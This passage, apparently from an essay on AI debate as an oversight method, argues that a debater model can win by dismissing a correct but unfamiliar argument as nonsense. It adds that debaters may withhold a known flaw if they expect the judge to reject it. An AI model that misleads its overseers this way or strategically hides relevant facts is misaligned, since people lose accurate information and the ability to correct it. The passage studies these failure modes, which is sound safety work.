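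The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. This may well hold when a debater can settle a dispute by pointing to a document or a short calculation. It is less clear for the accelerator, where the argument for the design may rest on many steps that the judge can't assess one by one. A debater could then win by calling the unfamiliar argument nonsense, because refuting that charge would require teaching the judge some physics, and the judge may not have the patience to learn it. Training on such verdicts would again reward the familiar side, which would now also have an articulate debater arguing for it.

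Debaters also have to know about the gap. Two copies of a model that has never learned of the allergy can't bring it up. Even if both debaters know about it, they have no reason to mention it if they expect the judge to dismiss it as ridiculous. Developers could reduce that risk by choosing judges who will follow a link, or by giving judges time to do so before they vote.
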